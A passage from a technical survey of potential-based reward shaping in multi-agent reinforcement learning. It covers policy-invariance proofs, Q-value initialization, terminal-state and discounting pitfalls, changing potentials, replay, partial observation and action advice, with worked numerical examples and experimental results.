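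Lu and colleagues use this layout to prove necessity. Let Δ be the amount by which the shaping reward favours the detour, which is 4 − 2 = 2 in the example. A potential-based reward has Δ = 0, because both routes begin and end in the same states. If Δ is not 0, they set the environment reward to Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without shaping and worse by Δ/2 with it. If Δ is negative, the detour is better by |Δ|/2 without shaping and worse by |Δ|/2 with it. The other agents have no influence in this game, so changing agent 1's best response changes the equilibrium.

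The proof uses a game built to suit the faulty reward, so the theorem shows only that if a shaping reward isn't potential-based, there may exist transitions and environment rewards for which it changes the equilibrium. Ng, Harada and Russell similarly say of the single-agent case that added rewards that aren't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the task. For example, if the environment reward on the direct route is 10, adding 2 points per step does no harm, because the direct route earns 12 and the detour 4.

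Some bonuses in the coordination game are harmless too. If the only addition is a plain bonus of 8 for entering s2, a match earns 18, a mismatch −2 and the safe branch 9. When both agents would choose by coin toss in s2, entering it is worth 8 on average, so agent 1 still stays out. All three original equilibria remain under the strict condition that Lu and colleagues use. With a bonus of 10, entering s2 is worth at least 10 to agent 1 if it responds well to whatever agent 2 does there, so the safe equilibrium disappears. A designer who wants the pair to coordinate might welcome that, but finding the threshold of 9 required solving the game, which is rarely possible in a task that needs reinforcement learning.

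Knowing how the environment reward ranks whole episodes can sometimes replace solving the game. For games with deterministic transitions, Abboud and Gal (2026) prove in *ARMS* that two rewards give an agent the same best responses to fixed opponents if both rank all trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in an episode) in the same order. A reward can meet this condition without being a difference of potentials.

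Preserving the ranking of outcomes is not enough when the other agents randomize. Suppose the penalty for a mismatch in the coordination game changes from −10 to −1,000. The three outcomes keep their order, and if agent 2 always picks a, agent 1 still does best to enter s2 and match. But if agent 2 picks a only 96% of the time, entering s2 and choosing a is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 9.2 in the original game, slightly more than the safe 9, and 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 1,000 = −30.4 with the larger penalty. Agents often randomize during training because they explore. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it preserves the differences between returns as well as their order.

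Bonuses that people or programs write by intuition usually lack this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards written by language models, including bonuses for milestones and penalties for stagnation, and does not claim that they are invariant. Even a one-time bonus can change which trajectory earns the most reward, as the 30 points for s5 did. Bonuses given at every step are riskier in tasks that end, because they favour long episodes and can teach the agent to delay finishing.

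### Shaping as a set of initial values

Shaping can help even when every path from the start gains the same total, because an agent learns from single steps long before it has accurate estimates of whole paths. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for a single agent that uses Q-learning, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on behaviour as writing the potential into the agent's Q-table before training starts.

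To see why, imagine two copies of an agent with the same learning rate. The shaped copy starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. The initialized copy receives no shaping reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Suppose both go through the same experience: they take action a in state s, receive the environment reward r and arrive in s′. With Q for the shaped copy's table, the corrections before scaling by the learning rate are

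shaped: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

initialized: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two corrections are equal. The tables start out differing by Φ(s), and every experience changes both by the same amount, so they differ by Φ(s) throughout training.

If agent 1 in the coordination game has a learning rate of 0.5, the shaped copy raises its estimate for action a in s1 from 0 to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 the first time it enters s2. The first time it chooses the safe branch, its estimate for b falls from 0 to −2.5. The initialized copy starts with 5 for both actions. After the same two moves, its estimate for a rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5, and its estimate for b falls to 5 + 0.5 × (0 − 5) = 2.5. In both copies, the estimate for a is now 5 points higher than the estimate for b, so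 the hint has made s2 attractive before the pair has learned to coordinate there. The agent has not yet used a reward from the environment to update either estimate.

To behave identically, the copies must also choose actions based only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. The greedy and ε-greedy rules do this, as does soft-max, which makes an action more likely the further its Q-value exceeds the others. A rule that picked actions in proportion to their Q-values would not meet this condition. With Q-values of 1 and 3, it would choose the better action 75% of the time, but adding a potential of 10 to both would make them 11 and 13 and reduce that share to 54%.

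Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to groups of independent learners by including every agent's action and reward in the experience. At each point in training, the shaped copy and the initialized copy choose each action with the same probability, so replacing one with the other does not change how the group learns. If the group converges, it converges to the same joint policies with the same probabilities.

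The equivalence also explains why shaping can change which equilibrium agents learn without changing the equilibria themselves. Initial Q-values act as beliefs about how promising each state is. Under the usual conditions for Q-learning, a single agent in a fixed environment eventually corrects these beliefs, so they affect only how long learning takes. In a group, an agent's early beliefs affect its early actions, and the other agents learn from those actions. By the time the agent has corrected its beliefs, its partners may have settled on policies that suit a different equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko cite Wellman and Hu, who found in 1998 that the joint policy a group learns is highly sensitive to initial beliefs.

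For agents with a Q-table and a fixed potential, Wiewiora recommends just setting the initial values, which requires no change to the learning algorithm. A shaping reward is more useful when there are too many states for a table and a neural network or another formula estimates the values, because adding F to each reward is easier than setting the formula's initial outputs. Devlin's thesis shows that the equivalence no longer holds if the potential changes during training, since the table's initial values cannot reflect later changes.

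The same view shows why a potential that ranks states correctly can still be a poor hint. Wiewiora warns that if initial Q-values are below the true ones, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The agent may keep repeating an action it has already tried because every untried action looks worse. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries something new after each disappointing result.

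Raising every non-terminal potential by a constant c makes the initial values more optimistic without changing how the states compare. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the shaping reward then falls by c(1 − γ) on each ordinary step and by c on the step into a terminal state. For γ = 0.99 and c = 10, those amounts are 0.1 and 10. The discounted total falls by c on every path, so the equilibria stay the same, but the agent's exploration can change a great deal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depends on how the potential relates to the initial Q-values and the environment rewards, and they derived shifts of this kind to make shaping more effective.

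### The ideal potential

The best value to put in the table for Φ(s) is V\*(s), the highest expected return the agent can get from state s. The shaped value of every state is then V\*(s) − V\*(s) = 0. The best action in each state has a shaped value of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because it can tell whether an action is the best from the average shaped reward for a single step.

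In the three-cell corridor from the first section, with γ = 0.9, the left-hand cell has a value of about 0.857 and the middle cell about 0.976. With these values as potentials, a successful step right from the left-hand cell gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.976 − 0.857 ≈ 0.021. A slip leaves the agent where it was and gives 0.9 × 0.857 − 0.857 ≈ −0.086. A step right succeeds with probability 0.8, so its average shaping reward is zero. An action that always leaves the agent in the same cell averages −0.086. The agent can learn to step right from these rewards alone, without waiting for value to spread back from the goal over several walks.

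A designer who knew V\* would not need to train the agent. Lu and colleagues note that calculating V\* requires the transition probabilities and rewards, which are usually unknown, so the practical aim is a good approximation. Klassen describes two approximations that Ng, Harada and Russell used. In a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, they estimated that each attempt brings the agent about 0.8 cells closer to the goal. Eight cells from the goal, the agent needs roughly 8/0.8 = 10 steps, so the potential there is −10.

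Their second grid had four numbered flags, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. That makes five subgoals. With n subgoals completed and an estimate of t steps for the task, the potential was

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

For t = 50 and n = 2, this gives −25. The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway to its next subgoal. This rough estimate can be wrong for many states, but its errors cannot change which policy is optimal.

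With several agents, each agent has its own value function, which depends on the equilibrium the group will play, so there is no single true value function to approximate. In the coordination game, assume the reward arrives on the step into the scoring state. If the agents will match in s2, the values of s1, s2 and s3 are 10, 10 and 9. Used as potentials, these values give agent 1 a shaping reward of 0 for entering s2 and −1 for taking the safe branch. If the agents would toss coins in s2, the values are 9, 0 and 9, and the shaping rewards become −9 for entering s2 and 0 for the safe branch. Each potential is ideal for its own equilibrium, and both leave the game's equilibria unchanged, but they push agent 1 in opposite directions on its first step. The designer therefore has to decide which equilibrium the group should reach before estimating how promising each state is.

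## Checking the conditions: episode ends, discounting, changing potentials and partial observation

Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged only if the potentials cancel along every path, and ordinary training code can prevent this. The cancellation can fail at the last step of an episode, when the shaping reward and the learning algorithm use different discount factors, or when a potential changes during training. Agents that see only part of the state need separate treatment, because the first proof for groups assumed that every agent sees the full state.

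### The last step of an episode

Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start), as the previous section showed. The agent never leaves the final state, so no later shaping reward cancels that state's potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that γᴺΦ(end) depends on what the agent does and can therefore change the best policy.

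Grześ gives an example with two goals, each of which ends the episode. From a state with potential 0, an agent can enter the first goal, which has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or the second, which has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first goal is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The first is therefore worth more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101, and discount factors in practice are nearly always higher. At γ = 0.99, the goal with no reward is worth 990 and the goal with a reward of 100 is worth 109.9.

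Giving both goals a potential of 0 fixes this problem. In his 2010 thesis, Grześ suggested dropping the shaping reward for the final step instead, but he later showed that this only moves the problem back by one state. The potential of the state before the goal is then not cancelled, so it can affect which goal an agent chooses.

The same mistake can create a new equilibrium in a multi-agent game. Grześ takes the coordination game from the first section and stops each episode after two steps, when the agents reach s4, s5 or s6. State s5, which follows a mismatch, has potential M, and every other state has potential 0. With γ = 1, the returns are as follows.

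| Outcome | Environment reward | Leftover potential | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| match, ending in s4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| mismatch, ending in s5 | −10 | M | M − 10 |
| safe branch, ending in s6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Mismatching becomes an equilibrium once M reaches 20, because an agent that switches to match its partner then gives up at least 10 to get 10. Above 20, the two matching equilibria disappear. The safe equilibrium disappears earlier, once M exceeds 18, because if both agents toss coins in s2, entering it is worth M/2 on average, which is then more than the safe reward of 9.

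Setting the potential of s5 to 0 restores the original game. Adding a third step to an end state with potential 0 also restores it, because the agents then lose M when they leave s5.

Grześ shows that when γ = 1, any constant is a safe terminal potential, not only zero, if every path ends and all terminal states share that constant. With discounting, a shared nonzero constant changes the task because the leftover depends on when the episode ends. If γ = 0.9 and every terminal state has a potential of 10, an agent that finishes after 5 steps keeps 5.9 points and one that finishes after 10 steps keeps 3.5. This difference gives the agent a reason to finish sooner that was not in the environment reward.

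A related mistake is to assume that adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that adding c at every step is the same as using the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −10. The addition is harmless in a task that never ends. In a task with episodes, the terminal states would also have a potential of −10 instead of 0, so a bonus for every step can teach an agent to delay finishing.

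### Time limits

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agents are in. Grześ applies the rule to these stops too, as do Müller and Kudenko. A state in which one episode runs out of time may occur partway through another, so the program should replace its potential with 0 only when the episode stops there.

Suppose a delivery robot trains without discounting, and its potential rises from 0 to 5 as it carries a parcel to the right door, then drops back to 0 on delivery. Each delivery earns 1 point. A robot standing at the door when time runs out keeps the 5 points from the rise in potential, while one that has just delivered its parcel has only the 1 point for delivery. The robot can therefore learn to hold on to its last parcel. If the program sets the potential to 0 at the time limit, the robot loses the 5 points either way and earns more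 by delivering.

Discounting makes the leftover smaller but may not make it negligible. At γ = 0.99, the final potential has a weight of 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.04 after 324 steps. The lava experiments in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* have a 324-step limit and keep the potential's usual value there, and shaping changes the difference between two policies' returns by at most 0.08 times the largest potential.

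There is a good reason to keep the usual value with some learning algorithms. A time limit is often just a convenience for the designer, and the task would go on without it. The algorithm can therefore add an estimate of the last state's value to the return, as if the episode had continued. This is called bootstrapping. In the shaped task, the correct estimate is V(end) − Φ(end), so the potential cancels after all:

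γΦ(end) + γ[V(end) − Φ(end)] = γV(end)

If the program also set the potential in the last shaping reward to 0, it would leave an error of −γΦ(end). The designer therefore has to check how the software treats time limits. The potential at the stop must be 0 if the software counts no reward after it, but should keep its usual value if the software bootstraps. At a true terminal state, such as a goal, the potential is always 0 because there is no later reward to estimate.

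Some planners deliberately keep the leftover potential. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can use the potential of the last state it considers as a rough estimate of later rewards. Grześ cites a theorem by Eck and colleagues that policy invariance holds in this case only as the planning horizon approaches infinity.

Another way to remove the leftover is to subtract it from the agent's reward in the last step. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for intrinsic motivation, which means extra rewards for exploring, such as bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent receives these bonuses during the episode, and a penalty at the end cancels them. Because of discounting, the penalty has to be larger than the bonuses. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus 500 steps later takes a penalty of about 152 points. A penalty of that size is hard to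 learn from, and Bahrpeyma reports that corrections of this type failed to beat unshaped exploration on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with long episodes.

### What the zero rule does to early learning

Setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode keeps the best policies the best, but it can make the last step look better or worse than it is. If potentials are positive and rise towards the goal, the agent loses the whole potential on the final step. With a goal reward of 1 and a potential of 5 just before the goal, that step gives 1 − 5 = −4. The total is still right because the agent gained the 5 points on the way, but an agent early in training may avoid the goal.

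In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) keep every potential below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1, so that reaching the goal always gives a positive reward.

Negative potentials cause the opposite problem, as in the previous section's example of an agent that gets a large shaping reward for stepping into lava. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* measured the effect on agents that saw a 7 × 7 area of the grid. In the first 500,000 training steps, 23% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 29% with a potential based on the shortest safe path, and 53% with one based on straight-line distance. With a 5 × 5 view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%.

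The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes during training, which matter if the agent is a real robot.

### One discount factor for shaping and learning

The γ in the shaping reward must equal the γ that the agent uses to discount its return, as Devlin and Kudenko state. A designer can easily break this condition by using the simpler difference Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) for an agent that learns with γ = 0.99. Grześ gives this difference as an example of a reward that loses the general guarantee.

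In that case, an agent that gains points when the potential rises loses the same number when it falls back, however long the agent waits in between. Suppose an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10. From there, it can wait or step to the goal, which has a reward of 1 and a potential of 0. The agent receives 10 points when it reaches the second state and loses those 10 when it steps to the goal.

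- If it goes to the goal on the next step, its return is 10 − 9.9 + 0.99 = 1.09.
- If it reaches the goal 100 steps after arriving, the repayment has shrunk to 3.66 and the goal reward to 0.37, so the return is 6.71.
- If it never goes to the goal, it keeps all 10 points.

The best policy is now to stay away from the goal forever. With the correct formula, the agent receives 9.9 points on arrival and loses 0.1 for each step it waits. This loss makes the shaping total the same for all three choices.

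More generally, if the shaping reward uses a factor g instead of γ, every non-terminal state the agent visits after the start adds (g − γ)Φ(s) to the return, discounted for delay. When g is larger than γ, positive potentials reward the agent for lingering, while negative potentials penalize every step and may lead it to prefer a quick but risky route.

The proof for groups considers one agent's return at a time. If agents discount at different rates, each agent's shaping reward must use that agent's own γ.

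Even when the factors match, a training log can mislead if it adds up shaped rewards without discounting. In some runs in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the agent never learned to reach the goal, yet episodes that ran out of time had undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with about 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. With a negative potential and γ below 1, shaping adds a small positive amount at every step, so the undiscounted sum grows with episode length. Someone watching only that sum would think the agent was doing well. The log should report the environment return separately.

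### Potentials that change during training

A person may want to revise a hint after watching the agents, and some programs estimate potentials from the agents' own experience and update them constantly. A 2004 thesis had argued that the potential must settle before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is unnecessary if the program evaluates each potential at the time the agent enters the state:

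F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. Suppose γ = 1 and a robot enters a junction with a potential of 4. While it is there, the manager raises the junction's potential to 7. When the robot leaves, the program must subtract 4, because that is what the robot received on arrival. If the program subtracts the current potential of 7 instead, the robot loses 3 points only because the potential changed during its stay. The program therefore has to store the potential it used on arrival.

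With this rule, the potentials cancel along the path whatever their values. The shaping total is again minus the first potential, so each agent's best responses and the group's equilibria stay the same. The terminal-state rule still applies. Bahrpeyma adds that in an endless task the potentials must stay within fixed bounds, because a potential that doubled at every step could grow faster than the discounting shrinks it.

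He also warns against extending the theorem to potentials that depend on the learner's own value estimates. The result then applies to a larger decision process whose state includes those estimates, and a guarantee for that process does not necessarily hold for the original task.

A changing potential also breaks the equivalence with initial Q-values. Suppose all potentials in the coordination game are 0 at first, so the shaped agent and the initialized agent both start with a table of zeros. The person then raises the potential of s2 to 10. With γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the shaped agent increases its estimate for entering s2 by 5 the next time it goes there. The initialized agent does not, so the two may now choose different actions, and their groups may reach different equilibria.

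Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that never stopped changing. In the first experiment, a single agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. It lost 1 point per step and received 100 at the goal. One version of the shaping drew a new potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a state. Another drew it between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which on average favoured moving away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the agents learned the 41-step route with both kinds of shaping and without any. The shaped agents took longer to learn it, as one would expect when shaping is useless or misleading.

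The second experiment used the coordination game with a safe reward of 5 instead of 9 and γ = 0.99. Each agent drew its own random potentials, either between 0 and 50 for every state or, with a bias towards s5, between 35 and 50 for s5 and between 0 and 15 for every other state. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times, with 500 training episodes each time.

Without shaping, the agents learned to match in fewer than 10% of runs. Both shaped groups did so more often, and no group settled on mismatching, even when the potentials favoured it.

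Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to changed exploration. The uniform random potentials contained no information about how to coordinate, so the result doesn't show that a good hint helped. The noise may have kept the agents trying s2 for longer. The experiment is mainly useful as a severe test of the guarantee, because the shaping rewards were often larger than any reward from the environment.

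### Replaying old experience under a new potential

Many learning algorithms store past steps and train on them again later. Each stored step contains the old state, the action, the reward and the new state. If the potential has changed since the step was stored, the designer has to decide what to do with the stored shaping reward.

Müller and Kudenko face this problem because they learn the potential during training. A vision-language model compares pairs of images and labels which is closer to the goal, and a second model learns a potential from these labels. After each update, the program recomputes the stored shaping rewards. The paper relies on the 2012 theorem for policy invariance, but that theorem requires the potentials from when the agent visited each state.

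Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to recompute a stored reward. For example, with γ = 1, a step from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 6 has a stored shaping reward of 2. An update then raises every potential by 10.

| Treatment of the stored step | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| keep the old reward | 6 − 4 | 2 |
| recompute both potentials | 16 − 14 | 2 |
| recompute only the new state's potential | 16 − 4 | 12 |

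The last method breaks the cancellation because it adds 10 points to every stored step between non-terminal states. An agent can then gain points by going round in circles, as the bicycle did in the first section.

Recomputing both potentials is sound at any given moment, because all the stored rewards come from one fixed potential and the original 1999 theorem applies. After the next update, however, the agent faces a different shaped task with different values to learn. Müller and Kudenko's description suggests that they use this method, though Bahrpeyma considers it too brief to be sure. If they do, the right justification is the 1999 theorem, applied separately to each version of the potential, rather than the 2012 theorem.

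Keeping the old rewards is consistent with the 2012 theorem along the path the agent actually took. But a learning algorithm combines stored steps from different times. It may combine an early step into a state, recorded when that state's potential was 6, with a later step out of it, recorded when the potential was 16, so that the agent gains 6 on entering the state and loses 16 on leaving it.

No storage method solves all of these problems. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and then clearing or reweighting the stored steps, which wastes some experience. He found no controlled study that compares the options. A clear advantage of recomputing both potentials and then freezing them for the last part of training is that this part is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. Algorithms that train only on fresh experience avoid the storage problem, but their value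 estimates must still adjust to a changing reward.

Reward normalization can interfere with the cancellation even when the potential is fixed. Some training programs divide each reward by a running estimate of how widely rewards vary. If that estimate changes between two steps, the agent gains a potential at one scale and loses it at another. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* used normalization in its experiments, so it describes the match between shaped and unshaped learning in them as only approximate.

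### Agents that see only part of the state

A delivery robot that can see the corridor it is in but not the queue for the lift on another floor observes only part of the state. Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 proof covers only agents that observe the full state. They write in their conclusion that the same arguments would work for potentials that depend on observations, but they do not prove it.

Potentials cancel as long as each time step has a single potential, which the agent gains on arrival and loses on departure. That potential can be computed from the full state or from what the agent observes. If the other conditions hold, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the average first potential, including policies that act on observations alone. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* uses this reasoning for a single agent with a limited view. Applying the same reasoning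 to each agent in turn, with the others' policies fixed, shows that the Nash equilibria are unchanged. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar two-step proof, first for one agent and then for a group. That proof is for episodic tasks, so it also depends on the terminal-state rule.

This result compares returns from the start of an episode. It is weaker than Lu and colleagues' condition, which requires each policy to be a best response in every state. An agent that cannot tell two states apart cannot choose a separate best action for each. The result does not show whether a learning algorithm will find an equilibrium from partial observations.

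The designer can base the potential on the true state or on what the agent observes. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with potential 5, and two doors that look identical to it have potentials of 2 and 8 because only one leads to the delivery address. With γ = 1, walking to a door gives a shaping reward of −3 or +3, and the robot cannot tell the two cases apart. If its Q-table has one entry for "at a door", no single initial value can match both potentials, so shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial Q-values. A potential based on the robot's observation would give both doors the same value, so the shaping rewards would be consistent but would not help the robot find the right door.

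*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* used potentials calculated from the full map, while the agent saw only a small area and had no memory. The agent had to find the single gap in either a wall or a strip of lava. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, from ten runs in each case.

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
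|---|---|---|---|
| wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The shortest-path potential helped with lava, where the unshaped agent often failed to find the gap. With a wall and the smaller view, the unshaped agent already did well, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. Those agents moved in loops until time ran out.

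The researchers suspected that the failures came from the small positive reward that a negative potential gives at every step. They raised all the non-terminal potentials by 1, which turned that reward into a small penalty, but two of ten runs still failed. The agent may have been unable to work out the effect of the potential from such a small view, or the reward normalization may have distorted the signal, but neither explanation has been tested.

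## Using advice that does not fit a state potential

A state potential rewards an action only through the state that follows it, but people often give other kinds of advice. A soccer coach recommends an action ("pass now") or praises an event, such as a tackle, without rating every position on the field. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) distinguishes four points at which a program can use advice: the reward, the learned values, the policy and the final choice of action. Advice in the reward can change which policy is best, whereas advice that influences only the choice of action can fade out during training and leave the task unchanged.

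### Potentials for actions

In 2003, Wiewiora and two co-authors extended potentials from states to pairs of a state and an action, so that Φ(s, a) expresses how promising action a looks in state s. They proposed two shaping rewards. Look-ahead advice compares the current pair with the next one, and look-back advice compares it with the previous one:

look-ahead: F = γΦ(next state, next action) − Φ(state, action)

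look-back: F = Φ(state, action) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ

Look-ahead rewards cancel along a path just as state potentials do, but they leave −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. The same holds from any later state. If Q is the value of an action without advice and Q′ its value with advice, then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Suppose a player can pass, with an expected return of 6, or shoot, with an expected return of 5. The coach rightly prefers the pass and gives it a potential of 3, against 0 for the shot. The shaped values are 6 − 3 = 3 for passing and 5 for shooting, so an agent that picks the higher value learns to shoot. The advice backfires because the agent receives the potential of the pass one step early, as part of the reward for the previous action, and loses it when it passes.

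The agent can correct for this by choosing the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the original values of 6 and 5. The advice then also guides the agent from the start. When every Q′(s, a) is still zero, the sum is 3 for passing and 0 for shooting, so the agent tries passing first, as it would if the designer had initialized the Q-table with Φ(s, a).

Look-back advice adds 3 points for the pass and subtracts 3/γ on the next step. From any state onward, these terms cancel except for the subtraction for the previous action. The agent can no longer change that action, so the subtraction is the same whether it now passes or shoots, and the choice needs no correction. If the episode ends, the program must still cancel the potential of the last action.

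### Policies that choose at random

Picking the action with the highest corrected value yields a single action, so it does not work when the best policy is random, as it is for an attacker who must stay unpredictable. It is also impractical when actions are continuous, such as the force on a car's wheels. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) adapted action potentials to policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly instead of reading the policy from a table.

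Their version uses an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates the value V(s) of each state. After every step, the program computes

δ = r + F + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted. The actor then changes θ in proportion to δ to make the chosen action more likely.

With look-ahead advice, δ contains −Φ(s, a), so an advised action looks worse than it is. The program therefore adds Φ(s, a) back in the actor's update but not in the critic's. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) point out in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this addition would remove the advice altogether if the program used the full return instead of the critic's estimate. With a critic, the advice still has some influence early in training, because the corrected term, r + γΦ(s′, a′) + γV(s′)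 − V(s), favours actions that lead to a state where the agent then follows the advice. This influence disappears once the critic's estimates account for it.

For look-back advice, the missing term would be the average potential of the previous action, given the current state. This term is the same for every action now available, and adding the same number to every action's score doesn't change the actor's expected update, because the action probabilities sum to 1. Xiao et al. therefore leave the term out.

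That argument covers subtracting the previous action's potential. The current action's potential is subtracted one step later, and the critic has to include that subtraction in its estimate for the next state. A critic whose only input is the state may be unable to do this. Suppose passing and holding the ball lead to the same next state. Holding has an environment reward of 1, and passing has a reward of 0 and a potential of 3. The shaping reward will subtract 3 points after a pass and nothing after holding, but V(s′) is the same in both cases. The pass therefore scores 2 points more than holding, and the actor learns the worse action. Giving the critic the previous state and action as extra inputs would solve the problem. The problem matters less in tasks where the next state reveals which action the agent took.

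In one of the 2022 experiments, advice about actions clearly beat a state potential. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill to its goal, so it must first roll backwards to gain momentum. It receives 100 points at the goal and loses points for using its engine, which encourages it to stay at the bottom. Without advice, the car learned to reach the goal in one of ten trials. With a potential that rose with its horizontal position, it succeeded in only two of ten, because that potential discourages rolling backwards. With a potential of 1 for pushing in the direction the car was already moving, and 0 otherwise, it succeeded in all ten.

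Advice about actions also helped on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to jump over a puddle and each jump succeeded with probability 0.2. The agent could not tell apart two cells next to the goal, so the best policy was random. The agent learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes with advice and 125 without.

### Shaping advice for a group

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to groups of agents and called it SAM. Each agent i has its own actor and critic. During training, the critics use the observations and actions of the whole group. After training, each actor chooses actions using only its own observation oᵢ.

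The potential Φᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) may depend on the actions of all agents, so a coach can advise one player to pass only if a teammate runs forward. At each step, all agents act, and the program calculates every agent's shaping reward Fᵢ and the error

δᵢ = rᵢ + Fᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

It uses δᵢ to improve the critic's estimate. With look-ahead advice, it then updates the actor by

θᵢ ← Γᵢ[θᵢ + α(δᵢ + Φᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ)]

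Here α is the actor's learning rate, and ∇log πᵢ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Γᵢ returns the parameters to a fixed, bounded region if they leave it. With look-back advice, the program drops the Φᵢ term.

The convergence proof rests on these assumptions:

- Every agent knows the actions of all the others at each step, and rewards are bounded.
- Under the agents' policies, the group can get from any state to any other, and it doesn't visit states in a fixed cycle.
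- The bounded region for each actor's parameters contains a stationary point, where the slope of the agent's return is zero.
- Each critic is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, none of which is redundant.
- The errors δᵢ and the slopes used in the updates are bounded, and the slope of log πᵢ changes smoothly with the parameters.
- Both learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sums are infinite while the sums of their squares are finite. The actor's rate shrinks faster, so that its ratio to the critic's rate goes to zero.

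Rates of 1/t for the actor and 1/t^0.6 for the critic would meet the last condition. Because the critic learns much faster, the proof can treat the actors as fixed while the critic settles. A linear critic settles on a single set of weights, and the actors then approach a point where their average updates are zero.

The remaining question is whether that point means anything in the original game. Let Jᵢ be agent i's expected return from the environment reward alone. Xiao and colleagues prove that, at the point the method reaches,

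size of the slope of Jᵢ ≤ Cᵢ × Eᵢ

where Cᵢ bounds the typical size of ∇log πᵢ, and Eᵢ is a bound on (1 + γ) times the critic's typical error. For example, if γ = 0.95, the critic is typically off by 0.1 and Cᵢ is 2, the slope is at most 2 × 1.95 × 0.1 = 0.39. With a perfect critic it would be zero.

The result therefore guarantees convergence near a stationary point, not a Nash equilibrium. A small slope means only that small changes to the agent's parameters gain little. Suppose an agent chooses between returns of 10 and 9, and its policy picks the worse action with probability p = 99.9%. If a single parameter x sets this probability through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the slope of the expected return has magnitude p(1 − p), or about 0.001. The agent is almost at a stationary point, but it could raise its expected return by nearly 1 by switching to the better action, which would be impossible in a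 Nash equilibrium. The 2022 paper explicitly distinguishes its notion of convergence from Nash equilibrium, so SAM's guarantee is weaker than the one for state potentials in the earlier sections.

### The particle-world tests

Xiao and his co-authors tested SAM in Particle World, a set of simple games in which agents move around a plane. Agents received an environment reward only when they reached a target or collided.

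| Task | Environment reward | Result with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | gain for reaching landmarks, loss for collisions | agents covered all landmarks; without advice, they did not even cover some |
| Physical deception | gain if any agent reaches the true target, loss if an adversary does | larger lead over the adversary and smaller swings in reward |
| Predator and prey | gain for predators when one touches the prey, loss for the prey | about as good as without advice |

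In the first two tasks, the designers assigned each agent its own landmark. With N agents and N landmarks, the simpler version of the advice used the potential

Φ = α exp(−β × sum of the agents' distances to their landmarks)

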